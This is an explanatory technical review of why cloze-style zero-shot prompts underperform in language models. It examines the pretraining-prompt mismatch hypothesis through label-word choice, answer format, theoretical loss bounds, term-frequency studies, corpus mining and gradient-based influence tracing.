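# How mismatch between pretraining text and task prompts limits the zero-shot performance of language models

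## Cloze prompts and the mismatch hypothesis

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Developers first train it on a very large text collection, without a particular task in mind. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a pretrained, or base, model. Zero-shot use means giving such a model a task without labelled examples of that task in either its training or the prompt (the text it receives). For instance, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, one can add a sentence with a gap after each review and check which words the model assigns high probability in the gap.

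Cloze prompting takes very little work, but it often performs rather badly. In 2022 several groups of researchers proposed the mismatch hypothesis, which says this happens because pretraining text contains little that resembles the handwritten prompt, or little from the task's field. The hypothesis is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations, chiefly that whoever wrote the prompt chose poor answer words or scored them badly.

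### Predicting words, then classes

Pretraining mostly teaches a model either to recover masked words or to predict the next word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained a network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. Their corpus was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. GPT models instead predict each token from the tokens before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking, in which everything to the right is hidden. Given "the early bird catches the worm", a masked-word model can use both "the early" and "catches the worm" to recover "bird", while a next-word model has only "the early".

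Neither kind of training involves classes. Devlin and colleagues added a new output layer for each classification task, with one row of weights per class, and trained it on labelled examples. The tasks in their main comparison had between 2,500 and 392,000 such examples each. Without labelled examples the new layer is useless, so this method cannot be used zero-shot.

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, formalised a way to keep the original word-prediction layer and change the input instead. A pattern $P$ turns an input $x$ into text with exactly one gap; the fixed wording that it places around the input is the template. A verbalizer $v$ assigns each class its own word from the model's vocabulary, the label word. If $M(w \mid z)$ is the raw score the model gives word $w$ in the gap of text $z$, the score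 of class $l$ is

$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x))$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the classes:

$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

The prediction is the argmax, the class with the highest score.

*AdaPrompt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example review "It's a charming journey." A template appends "In summary, this movie is [gap]." and the model predicts the missing word. Let "good" stand for positive and "bad" for negative. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.21, "good" 0.12 and "bad" 0.03, and the rest to other words (the numbers are invented). The classifier applies a softmax to the raw scores of the two label words only, which is equivalent to dividing each word's probability by their sum. Positive therefore gets 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8 and negative gets 0.2, so the prediction is positive.

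The 0.21 on "great" contributed nothing, although it was the model's best guess and a good sign of a favourable review. The procedure also always returns a class. If the template is so odd that nearly all the probability goes to punctuation, with 0.0004 on "good" and 0.0005 on "bad", the answer is still "negative", on a difference of 0.0001. According to *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020), a verbalizer should use label words that fit the gap if and only if their class is the right one. Real label words meet this condition only roughly, since many unfavourable reviews would more naturally end in "dull" than in "bad".

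Cloze prompts can also be used with next-word models. Van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models* that one can either put the gap at the end or fill in each label word in turn and score the whole text.

### The recurring test sets

Most of the evidence on the hypothesis comes from a handful of public test sets.

- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, and is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark for English sentence understanding.
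- IMDB, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for testing and as many for training.
- Yelp has customer reviews, in a two-class version (positive or negative) and a five-class version (number of stars), both built by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*.
- AG News, from the same paper, has 7,600 test articles, each a title and a description, on world affairs, sport, business or science and technology.
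- DBPedia, also from that paper, has titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles, which the model must sort into 14 kinds of thing, such as companies or films.
- TREC has 500 factual test questions, to sort by the kind of answer they call for; Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers*, defined its six main classes.
- MMLU has exam questions with four options each in 57 subjects, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered from freely available sources online.

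Schick and Schütze's zero-shot results with RoBERTa-large, a masked-word model based on BERT, suggest how large the shortfall is. On AG News their patterns averaged 69.5% accuracy, and the best pattern, picked with hindsight, reached 79.4%. On five-star Yelp the average was 33.8% and the best 40.8%. Guessing would give 25% on AG News and 20% on Yelp, while ordinary supervised training of the same model on 1,000 labelled examples gave 86.9% and 63.0%. So the model learned something relevant to both tasks in pretraining, but the zero-shot prompts fail to elicit a good deal of it.

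### The hypothesis in 2022

Chen and colleagues attributed poor zero-shot performance to the pretraining text. In their example from TREC, the model has to fill the gap in "Can you tell me the [gap]: What are the twin cities?" with a word for the kind of answer wanted. They argued that pretraining corpora, typically books plus Wikipedia, rarely contain strings like this one, even in paraphrase, so the model fills the gap badly. Their remedy was further training on retrieved text that resembles the prompt. Without that training, RoBERTa-large averaged 45.5% with their two TREC templates. Always answering "description" would score 27.6%, because 138 of the 500 questions belong to that class, so the prompt does convey some information, though not much.

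The label words may explain some of the failure on the twin-cities question, and rare phrasing may not be a cause at all. Chen and colleagues give "definition" as the correct label, and in Li and Roth's scheme definition questions are by far the largest subtype of the description class. But the six label words Chen and colleagues chose for TREC are "explanation", "description", "person", "location", "number" and "entity". A model that put "definition" in the gap, as a sensible English speaker might, would get no credit.

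The claim about the corpus also had no count to support it. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, but RoBERTa's pretraining data, which Chen and colleagues list themselves, also included news, stories and general web text, where the phrase "can you tell me" is presumably more common than in an encyclopedia.

Others reached similar ideas the same year. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, used the term "language discrepancy" for differences between the pretraining corpus and the task's text, such as those in vocabulary, word frequency and syntax. They hypothesized that a template works better the more it reduces this discrepancy. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that a prompt works better the more often it occurs, in some variation, in the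 training data.

Since pretraining corpora are huge and often private, both groups measured familiarity through the model, using perplexity. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it. Suppose a three-token text gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.609 and −2.526; their average is −1.609; and exp(1.609) is 5. On average the model was as uncertain as if it faced five equally likely words at every step. Replace the last token with one of probability 0.001 and the perplexity rises to about 21.5, so in a short text a single odd word can dominate the figure.

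A masked-word model does not predict each token from only the tokens before it, so the usual substitute for standard perplexity conditions each token on all the others in the sentence. Lu and colleagues found that this version gives longer sentences a lower perplexity simply because they are longer, so they used only sentences of 14 or 15 words in their pilot study.

### Four kinds of mismatch, and one that cloze prompts remove

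"Mismatch" can refer to at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

The twin-cities example was meant to show the effect of template wording. Gonen and colleagues provide the clearest illustration. They tested OPT 175B, a next-word model with 175 billion parameters, on the AG News task using several phrasings. Accuracy was 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The articles came from the same test set and the prompts listed the same answer choices, so the 30-point difference comes from the wording of the question alone. The result doesn't establish whether the wording's familiarity explains the difference, and the lower-scoring question doesn't look unusual.

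Mismatch in subject domain comes from the input itself. A medical note or a restaurant review may be unlike anything common in the corpus, even if the template is natural. DBPedia helps test whether domain mismatch alone explains poor zero-shot performance, because its texts are Wikipedia abstracts and RoBERTa's pretraining data included Wikipedia. If it did, RoBERTa should do well on DBPedia. In Chen and colleagues' tests the model averaged 56.3%, while a simple word-counting classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the full labelled set reached 96.6%. Some of that gap comes from the classifier's 560,000 labelled examples, but unfamiliar subject matter can hardly explain the rest.

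The template "Introduction to the [gap]" may also have hurt accuracy on DBPedia, as may the label words, which include "officer" for the class Office Holder, a word few people would use for a senator. Label-word mismatch occurs when the model gives the chosen word a low probability in the gap even though the class is right. It is easy to confuse with template mismatch because experiments often change both at once. Lu and colleagues, working with Chinese reviews, compared the template "[very/not] pleased" with the deliberately absurd "[yellow/green] black", and accuracy on shopping reviews fell from 73.1% to 50.5%, which is chance. The swap replaced the label words along with the rest of the phrase, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop.

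The fourth kind is answer format. The MMLU prompt prints four lettered options and ends with "Answer:", and Hendrycks and colleagues took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's prediction. The model must match each option to its letter and then produce the letter. The cloze format leaves the options out of the prompt and scores the full text of each one as a continuation. With the same knowledge, a model might do well in one format and fail in the other, which is why *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two across 22 models. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, versions up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, the chance level, and the version with 175 billion scored 37.7% zero-shot. These scores don't establish whether the smaller models lacked the facts or were unable to use the format.

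All four differ from what Lu and colleagues call the objective gap, the difference between what a model is trained to do (predict words) and what the task requires (choose a class). Devlin and colleagues bridged that gap with a new output layer. Cloze prompts largely remove it, because filling in a blank is the pretraining objective. Producing the letter "B" is also word prediction, so the lettered format uses the same objective in an unfamiliar way. Lu and colleagues concluded that the mismatch remaining after prompting is largely a matter of language. The twin-cities example suggests that the choice of label words also contributes to it.

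### Base models in 2026

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further on instructions paired with good responses. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, describes the vast majority of proprietary models as instruction-tuned. It asks instruction-tuned models to write out an answer and uses cloze scoring only for base models. An instruction such as "classify this review" resembles text from an instruction-tuned model's later training, so the 2022 argument does not apply unchanged to these models.

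The mismatch hypothesis still applies to base models, which developers need to evaluate long before they have a model to instruction-tune. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model family, uses one set of tests for early, low-compute decisions on models below about a billion parameters, another for the main pretraining run, and a third for chat. Cloze scoring is common in tests of base models. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual pretraining corpus, uses it because lettered multiple choice gives random results early in training. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for zero-shot tests on the grounds that base models typically need solved examples in the prompt before they will produce option letters.

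The choice between cloze scoring and lettered options can change which training data a developer buys or builds. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared small models that differed only in their pretraining text. They scored six Norwegian models with two setups. One used cloze scoring and counted correct answers, while the other used lettered options and recorded the probability of the right letter. The two setups ranked the corpora in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the corpus that came first under one came last under the other. Answer format may not be the only cause, because the setups also normalised and averaged scores differently. Both put five solved examples in the prompt, so neither measured zero-shot performance. Across the paper's wider comparisons, cloze scoring tracked training progress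 better than lettered options in models of two billion parameters. Its advantage shrank in three models of seven to nine billion, though Qian and colleagues consider three models too few to settle the effect of size.

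## What theory predicts about unfamiliar prompts

The mismatch hypothesis holds that models predict badly on prompts that are rare in pretraining text, and the mathematics supports only part of this claim. A model with an excellent average loss may still predict rare text very badly, but it won't necessarily do so. A prompt can also fail for a reason unrelated to how well the model learned the corpus.

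### How much error an average can hide

Call the text before the next word, or around a gap, a context. For each context $c$ the corpus has some true distribution $p^*(w \mid c)$ over the missing word $w$, and the model supplies an estimate $p(w \mid c)$. The model's excess loss at $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c) = \sum_w p^*(w \mid c)\,\log\frac{p^*(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c)}$$

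This is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach in that context. It is never negative. Let $e$ be its average over contexts drawn from the pretraining text. Now choose any set $S$ of contexts, say everything that resembles a certain prompt, and let $d$ be the probability that a context from the pretraining text falls in $S$. The overall average is a weighted sum of the averages inside and outside the set:

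$$e = d\,\bar{e}_S + (1-d)\,\bar{e}_{\text{rest}}$$

The second term can't be negative, so dropping it gives $\bar{e}_S \le e/d$. A model reaches that limit if all its error falls on $S$.

Suppose $e$ is 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and $d$ is one in a million. The bound is then 10,000 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 words would have an excess loss of at most 10.8 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Prompts of this sort would have to make up about a thousandth of the corpus before the bound guaranteed anything better than uniform guessing. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, note the same worst case, in which a thousandth of the text can have a thousand times the average error.

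A very small excess loss can change an answer. In the earlier film-review example, "good" had a probability of 0.12 and "bad" 0.03. Suppose those were the true corpus probabilities, and a model gave each word 0.075 but matched the corpus on all remaining words. Its excess loss would be only 0.029 nats, but the classifier would be tied between the two answers.

Still, $e/d$ is only an upper limit. A lookup table with a separate entry for every context might come close to it, because training on one context doesn't change the table's predictions for any other. A neural network uses the same weights for all contexts, so training on "overall, the film was" also changes its predictions after "in summary, this movie is". Models predict ordinary prose well even though almost any thirty-word passage of it is new to them.

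The value of $d$ therefore also depends on which set we assign the prompt to. The exact prompt has a $d$ of practically zero, while the set of "sentences in which a reviewer sums up a film", which includes the prompt, has a much larger one. The bound is tighter for the larger set, but it limits only the average over that set, and the prompt may be among the worst members.

Theory can also measure mismatch by a task's distance from the pretraining tasks instead of its frequency among them. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that the extra error on a shifted mix of tasks grows at most linearly with its Wasserstein distance from the pretraining mix (roughly, how far one mix must move to become the other). A task absent from pretraining can therefore have a low error if it is close to tasks that were present. The theorem concerns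 few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples. Computing the distance for a real corpus would also require an inventory of its tasks.

### A perfect model can still answer wrongly

If $e$ is zero, the model reproduces the corpus exactly, but it would still be no help with the task when given the earlier twin-cities prompt. That prompt begins "Can you tell me the [gap]", and the most likely word for the gap in real text is probably "answer", which isn't one of the six label words.

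Saunshi and colleagues give a similar example, in which ":)" and ":(" are the labels for a film review. After a real review, the next token is more likely to be "The", starting another sentence, than ":)". Comparing only the two emoticons avoids this problem, but then the prediction depends on punctuation habits in the corpus. Synonyms that split the probability between them can cause similar problems.

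The closest thing to a theory of zero-shot prediction itself concerns images. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, study models trained on pictures with captions, which classify a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "photo of a cat". They compare this method with a classifier trained directly on labels and split the performance gap into three parts. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of training pairs and prompts. Prompt bias measures how badly the chosen prompts fit the pretraining and test distributions. The third part comes from using captions as a stand-in for pictures.

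Mehta and Harchaoui warn that prompting means something different for language models, so their theorem doesn't apply, but two of their terms are still useful. Estimation error is the difference between a language model's probabilities after the prompt and the corpus's. Prompt bias occurs when the corpus's own probabilities favour the wrong label. Fitting the same corpus more closely reduces estimation error but doesn't change prompt bias.

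A model with prompt bias may still give the right answer enough probability for repeated sampling to find it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that average loss can be a poor predictor of later performance, and that methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best depend on how much probability the model gives to good responses. A model that gives the right answer a 5% probability might do well with such a method but still fail a zero-shot test that counts only its top choice.

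### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi and colleagues asked when a low pretraining loss guarantees good classification. Their condition is that the task be "natural". A two-class task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if a weighted sum of the true probabilities of all possible next words can classify texts with an average loss of at most $\tau$. The weights must be the same for every text and no larger than $B$ in size. A cloze classifier is a special case, with a positive weight on "good", a negative weight of the same size on "bad" and zero on everything else.

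For a natural task, the classification loss with the model's probabilities in place of the true ones is at most

$$\tau + B\sqrt{\frac{2e}{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how well the corpus covers the task: it is the largest number, up to 1, such that every task text is at least $\gamma$ times as probable in the corpus as in the task. If the task's texts are simply a slice of the corpus with probability $d$, then $\gamma = d$, and $e/d$ reappears under the root.

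The proof keeps the weights fixed and replaces the true probabilities with the model's. This changes each score by at most $B$ times the total absolute difference between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of that difference is at most twice the KL divergence, so the squared change in score averages at most $2B^2e$ over the corpus. Moving from corpus texts to task texts multiplies this average by at most $1/\gamma$, and taking the square root gives the second term.

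With realistic numbers the guarantee is too loose to be useful, partly because label words with low probabilities weaken it even when the prompt is common in the corpus. In the film-review example, the two label words' probabilities differ by only 0.09, so the weights must be about 50 to bring the logistic loss down to 0.01. With $e = 0.01$ and perfect coverage ($\gamma = 1$), the second term is then about 7, while always guessing fifty-fifty gives a loss of 0.69. If $\gamma$ is one in a million, the second term rises to about 7,000.

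Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version with a less pessimistic coefficient, which compares the model's errors on task text with its errors on the corpus. In this version, rare text carries no penalty if the errors are spread evenly. Supporters and critics of the mismatch hypothesis disagree about whether they are, and the theory does not settle the question.

This isn't strictly a zero-shot result, because the weights have to be fitted on labelled examples. The step from true to model probabilities holds for any fixed weights, including a cloze classifier's. But without fitting, nothing ensures that the weights are good, and $\tau$ becomes the loss that the chosen label words would give with a perfect model, so prompt bias affects it. We also can't measure $e$ for a real model, because that would require knowing the true entropy of human text.

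### Inferring the task from solved examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explicitly treat prompts as improbable text in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each pretraining document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "Wikipedia biography", which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a model that moves at random through unseen states and emits a token from each. Biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A few-shot prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" goes from nationality to a new name, which biographies seldom do.

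A model that has learned the pretraining distribution exactly will weigh every concept by how well it explains the prompt. The odd jumps between examples can mislead it, but each example also contains ordinary text that points to the right concept $\theta^*$. With examples of $k$ tokens, Xie and colleagues show that the model still finds the task if, for every other concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

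The left side adds up, token by token, how differently the two concepts predict an example. The right side is an upper bound on the error from the jump into each example and from the delimiter, such as a line break. The bound for the jump, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$, is 4.6 nats if the rarest hidden state opens a document 1% of the time. If the left side exceeds the right by 0.5 nats per example, each example multiplies the odds of the wrong concept by about 0.61, and ten examples reduce them to 0.7% of their starting value. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the prediction becomes the best possible.

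The theorem gives no guarantee for prompts with zero examples. The mismatch it mainly deals with is the jump from one example to the next, which a zero-shot prompt doesn't have. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) divides few-shot error into the trained model's generalisation error and its failure to select the right task from the examples. With a zero-shot prompt, the model has to select the task from the template and the input alone.

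Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. It collapsed when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. It also collapsed when the pretraining text had random transitions, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so familiar token pairs weren't enough without the larger structure. In one setting, zero-shot prompts beat prompts with a few examples, and they suspect that the unnatural few-shot format was the cause.

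Average loss was a poor guide to accuracy on the prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples per prompt, a 16-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and 84.7% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but scored 95.8%. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, likewise found that among models trained to nearly the same, near-optimal loss on artificial text, the larger ones did better on later tasks. But they tested the models by fine-tuning them or by training a classifier on their internal representations. Two models with identical, correct word probabilities would give identical cloze answers on any text the corpus could contain, so this finding has little bearing on zero-shot prompts unless they contain text that could not appear in the corpus.

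Several of Xie and colleagues' assumptions don't hold for real models. Human text isn't a mixture of hidden Markov models, the task may not be among the pretraining concepts, and no model fits its corpus exactly. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) replaces the exact fit with the weaker requirement that some pretraining algorithm can learn the distribution. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), one later guarantee still requires the pretraining distribution to be a mixture of the downstream tasks.

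Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn from examples in a Bayesian way. If the order of the examples carries no information, letting a Bayesian model generate further examples before it answers shouldn't change its prediction on average. In some settings, the language models' predictions did change on average. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference over independent examples, but weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' theory, because the order of examples matters somewhat under a hidden Markov model.

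### Why two wordings with one meaning get different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account that doesn't mention the corpus. A model turns a prompt into vectors called hidden states, one layer after another. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, $\Delta h$ their difference, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the correct answer $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near $h_0$, together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives approximately

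$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

On multiple-choice science questions, the distance $\|\Delta h\|$ in Llama 3.2 3B grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu conclude that an image classifier draws pictures of the same class together, but a language model pushes equivalent prompts apart, which makes it hard to equalise their outputs.

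The argument has the same weakness as reading $e/d$ as a prediction, because a high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't imply one. A linear approximation is also doubtful over such a distance, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. The comparison with images looks unsound too. For the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and part of the growth may reflect longer vectors.

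They also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability fell from 2.49, a factor of about twelve in probability, to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. But copying one computation into another should make the results more alike whatever caused the difference. The experiment therefore shows where the difference passes through the model, not why the model treats the wordings differently.

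They also found that in nine of the eleven models, all with four billion parameters or fewer, the template explained more of the variation in the answer's raw score than the question did. This needn't affect accuracy, since a template that raises every option's score equally leaves the choice unchanged. Four of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", while at least four others stop right after the last option. To a person they all ask the same thing, but in real text a list of options that ends there may well be followed by the next question. A model that had learned this correctly would put less probability on the answer letter after such a list. Some of the sensitivity to templates may therefore be prompt bias, which the distance between hidden states can't separate from estimation error.

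## Searching the pretraining text for the task

Theory does not determine how much task-like text a real corpus contains, but several large corpora are public, so researchers can search them. The Pile is 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. C4 holds about 160 billion tokens of web pages, and the developers of the OLMo models publish all their training data. Searches of these collections have found a good deal of text that resembles common test tasks, though often in a different form from the prompt. They provide much less evidence about whether that text explains a model's success.

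### Common numbers and hard sums

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text. They used GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile. They split the Pile at white space and counted how often each integer of up to six digits appeared. They also counted how often two or three terms, such as 24 and "hours", appeared within five words of each other.

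The multiplication questions looked like "Q: What is 24 times 18? A:", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Other sets used addition, replaced the operator with "#" so that the model had to infer it from solved examples, or asked for conversions such as hours into minutes. For each first number, Razeghi and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the second numbers. The performance gap is the average accuracy for the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the average accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

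With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. Ranking the questions by how often the first number appears near the correct answer gave a gap of 89.9 points. With 16 examples of converting minutes to seconds, accuracy was 58.4% and the gap was 82.7 points.

All of these large gaps come from few-shot prompts. With zero-shot prompts, the model got 5.4% of the multiplications and 1.6% of the additions right, and the gaps were 18.0 and 8.4 points. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on addition to 88.2%. The numbers were equally familiar in both conditions, so rare numbers can't explain the zero-shot failure. More likely, the bare question didn't make clear what sort of answer should follow, which is closer to a mismatch in wording or answer format.

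Frequency is also hard to separate from difficulty. The most common numbers in English text tend to be small or round, and 10 times 37 is easier than 87 times 37 regardless of how often the numbers appear. Even the rare numbers in the test occurred millions of times in the Pile. With two examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was only 16.8 points for addition, perhaps because round numbers help less there, although accuracy near 90% also leaves less room for a gap. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap vanished with eight examples. But difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, because multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are about the same size. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow that confounders may remain.

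In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired related phrases from exam questions and their answers, then counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases. They compared these counts with the accuracy of Pythia models, which were trained on the same corpus. Accuracy generally rose with the count in models above 410 million parameters. But small models scored below 10% on MMLU questions with counts of around 150, far worse than the 25% they would get by guessing. When Wang and colleagues read those questions, they found more maths and reasoning problems than in the other questions, so the groups differed in the kind of question as well as in frequency.

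A cleaner comparison would change only the words in a problem. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) does this for grammar, using pairs of sentences in which the model should prefer the grammatical one. For base models, the average gap between common and extremely rare words was only 1.5 points. For a few constructions, rare words did much more harm when the model had to answer a yes-or-no question about grammaticality. Judging grammar is very different from multiplying, but the small average gap suggests that rare vocabulary alone needn't hurt much.

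### Turning a template into a search

A number can appear often in text that contains no examples of the task. In their mining study, van de Kar and colleagues looked for passages that could serve as labelled examples without editing.

Van de Kar and colleagues rewrote each template as a regular expression, a search pattern with open slots. The prompt for reviews is "[review] It was [gap]." The matching search finds a sentence containing "is good" or "was good" and takes the next sentence as a positive example. A sentence that follows one containing "is bad" or "was bad" becomes a negative example. Suppose a web page reads "The hotel was good. Staff brought extra towels before we asked." The search would keep the sentence about towels and label it positive. The researchers left out the sentence containing "good" or "bad" because a classifier could label it correctly just by spotting that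 word.

They searched 9.8% of C4 and kept at most 40,000 examples per class. An optional filter then classified each mined example with an ordinary zero-shot prompt. Of the examples whose predicted label differed from the mined label, the filter removed the 10% with the most confident predictions. They then trained RoBERTa-base, with a new output layer, on the remaining examples. The method uses no human labels but involves a lot of further training.

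The table gives average accuracy in percent on 12 test sets. The inference sets ask whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task type | Prompt, one label word per class | Prompt, several label words | Mining with filter | Training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (5 sets) | 78.1 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 94.2 |
| Topic (3 sets) | 32.9 | 46.6 | 71.9 | 90.4 |
| Inference (4 sets) | 47.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 82.3 |
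| All 12 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 89.3 |

Using more label words accounts for much of the improvement. It raised prompting's score by 6.6 points with no extra training. Mining without the filter averaged 61.6% with one label word per class and 70.8% with several.

Most of mining's advantage over the better prompt comes from topic classification. On inference the advantage is only half a point, and on one of the four inference sets mining did 5 points worse. To find inference examples, the search took pairs of neighbouring sentences joined by a word such as "Therefore" or "However", and these pairs often made no sense. In one of them, "March 13, coming soon" is treated as following from "A smile does go a long way!"

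The sentiment examples were noisy too. Van de Kar and colleagues checked 20 by hand and found that 40% expressed weak sentiment or none. One sentence mined as a negative example said that a device "performed amazing!!" A classifier trained on tens of thousands of these examples still reached 87.4%.

Van de Kar and colleagues suggest that prompting works partly because the pretraining text contained similar examples. Their search shows that such examples are plentiful on the web, but not that RoBERTa learned from them, because RoBERTa was not pretrained on C4, although its corpus did include other web text. The mined classifier was also trained on thousands of extra examples and the prompted model on none, so the performance gap between them is a poor measure of what RoBERTa learned in pretraining.

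### Patterns that mine well and prompt badly

Patterns that find good examples in the corpus don't always make good prompts, though they should if prompts worked because the corpus contained matching examples. Van de Kar and colleagues compared three patterns on the five sentiment sets, without the filter. Star ratings ("5 stars" against "1 star") scored 72.1% when used for mining and 51.0% when used as a prompt. "Good" against "bad" scored 72.0% for mining and 78.1% as a prompt. "I love" against "I hate" was the best pattern for mining, at 85.5%, but scored only 73.1% as a prompt. So the corpus has useful text around star ratings, even though they make a poor prompt.

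On three of the five test sets, the star-rating prompt scored exactly what a classifier would score by always giving the more common answer, so the model had evidently put almost every review in the same class. This would happen if the model gave "5" a higher probability than "1" before the word "stars", whatever the review said. Mining avoids this problem because it samples the classes equally often during training. If this bias explains the star-rating prompt's failure, the fault lies in the label words and the scoring, and a corpus with more star ratings might not fix it.

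The two methods agreed much better when the pattern was fixed and only the label words changed. "Good" and "bad" ranked last under both, while "incredible" and "horrible" ranked first, scoring 83.1% with prompting and 87.3% with mining. "Good" must be far more common in C4 than "incredible", but people also use it in lukewarm sentences, which may be why the rarer word is the better label.

### Which passages move the model

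Regular expressions find text that a person considers relevant. Han and Tsvetkov (2022), in *ORCA*, tried instead to locate the pretraining examples that support a model's prompted answers. Their approach relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text gives the direction in which a training step on that text would change the model's weights. If a passage and a question with its correct answer have similar gradients, training on the passage should also make the correct answer more probable. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested a scoring rule that they say corresponds to Han and Tsvetkov's. It gives passage $z$ and question $q$ the score

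$$\frac{\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q)}{\|\nabla L(z)\|\,\|\nabla L(q)\|}$$

where $L$ is the loss. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Dividing by their lengths stops long, odd passages with huge gradients from topping every list.

Chang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4 and gave it 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each prompt, they ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the ten top-ranked sentences separately, and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer.

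Sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points on average. The sentences that the cosine rule chose raised it by 0.65 points, even though its top ten included a sentence stating the fact for only 36% of the prompts. Chang and colleagues developed a refined rule, TrackStar, whose chosen sentences raised it by 0.90 points. They also searched all 365 million passages of C4. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact in the top ten for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability about 2.5 times as much as those from keyword search.

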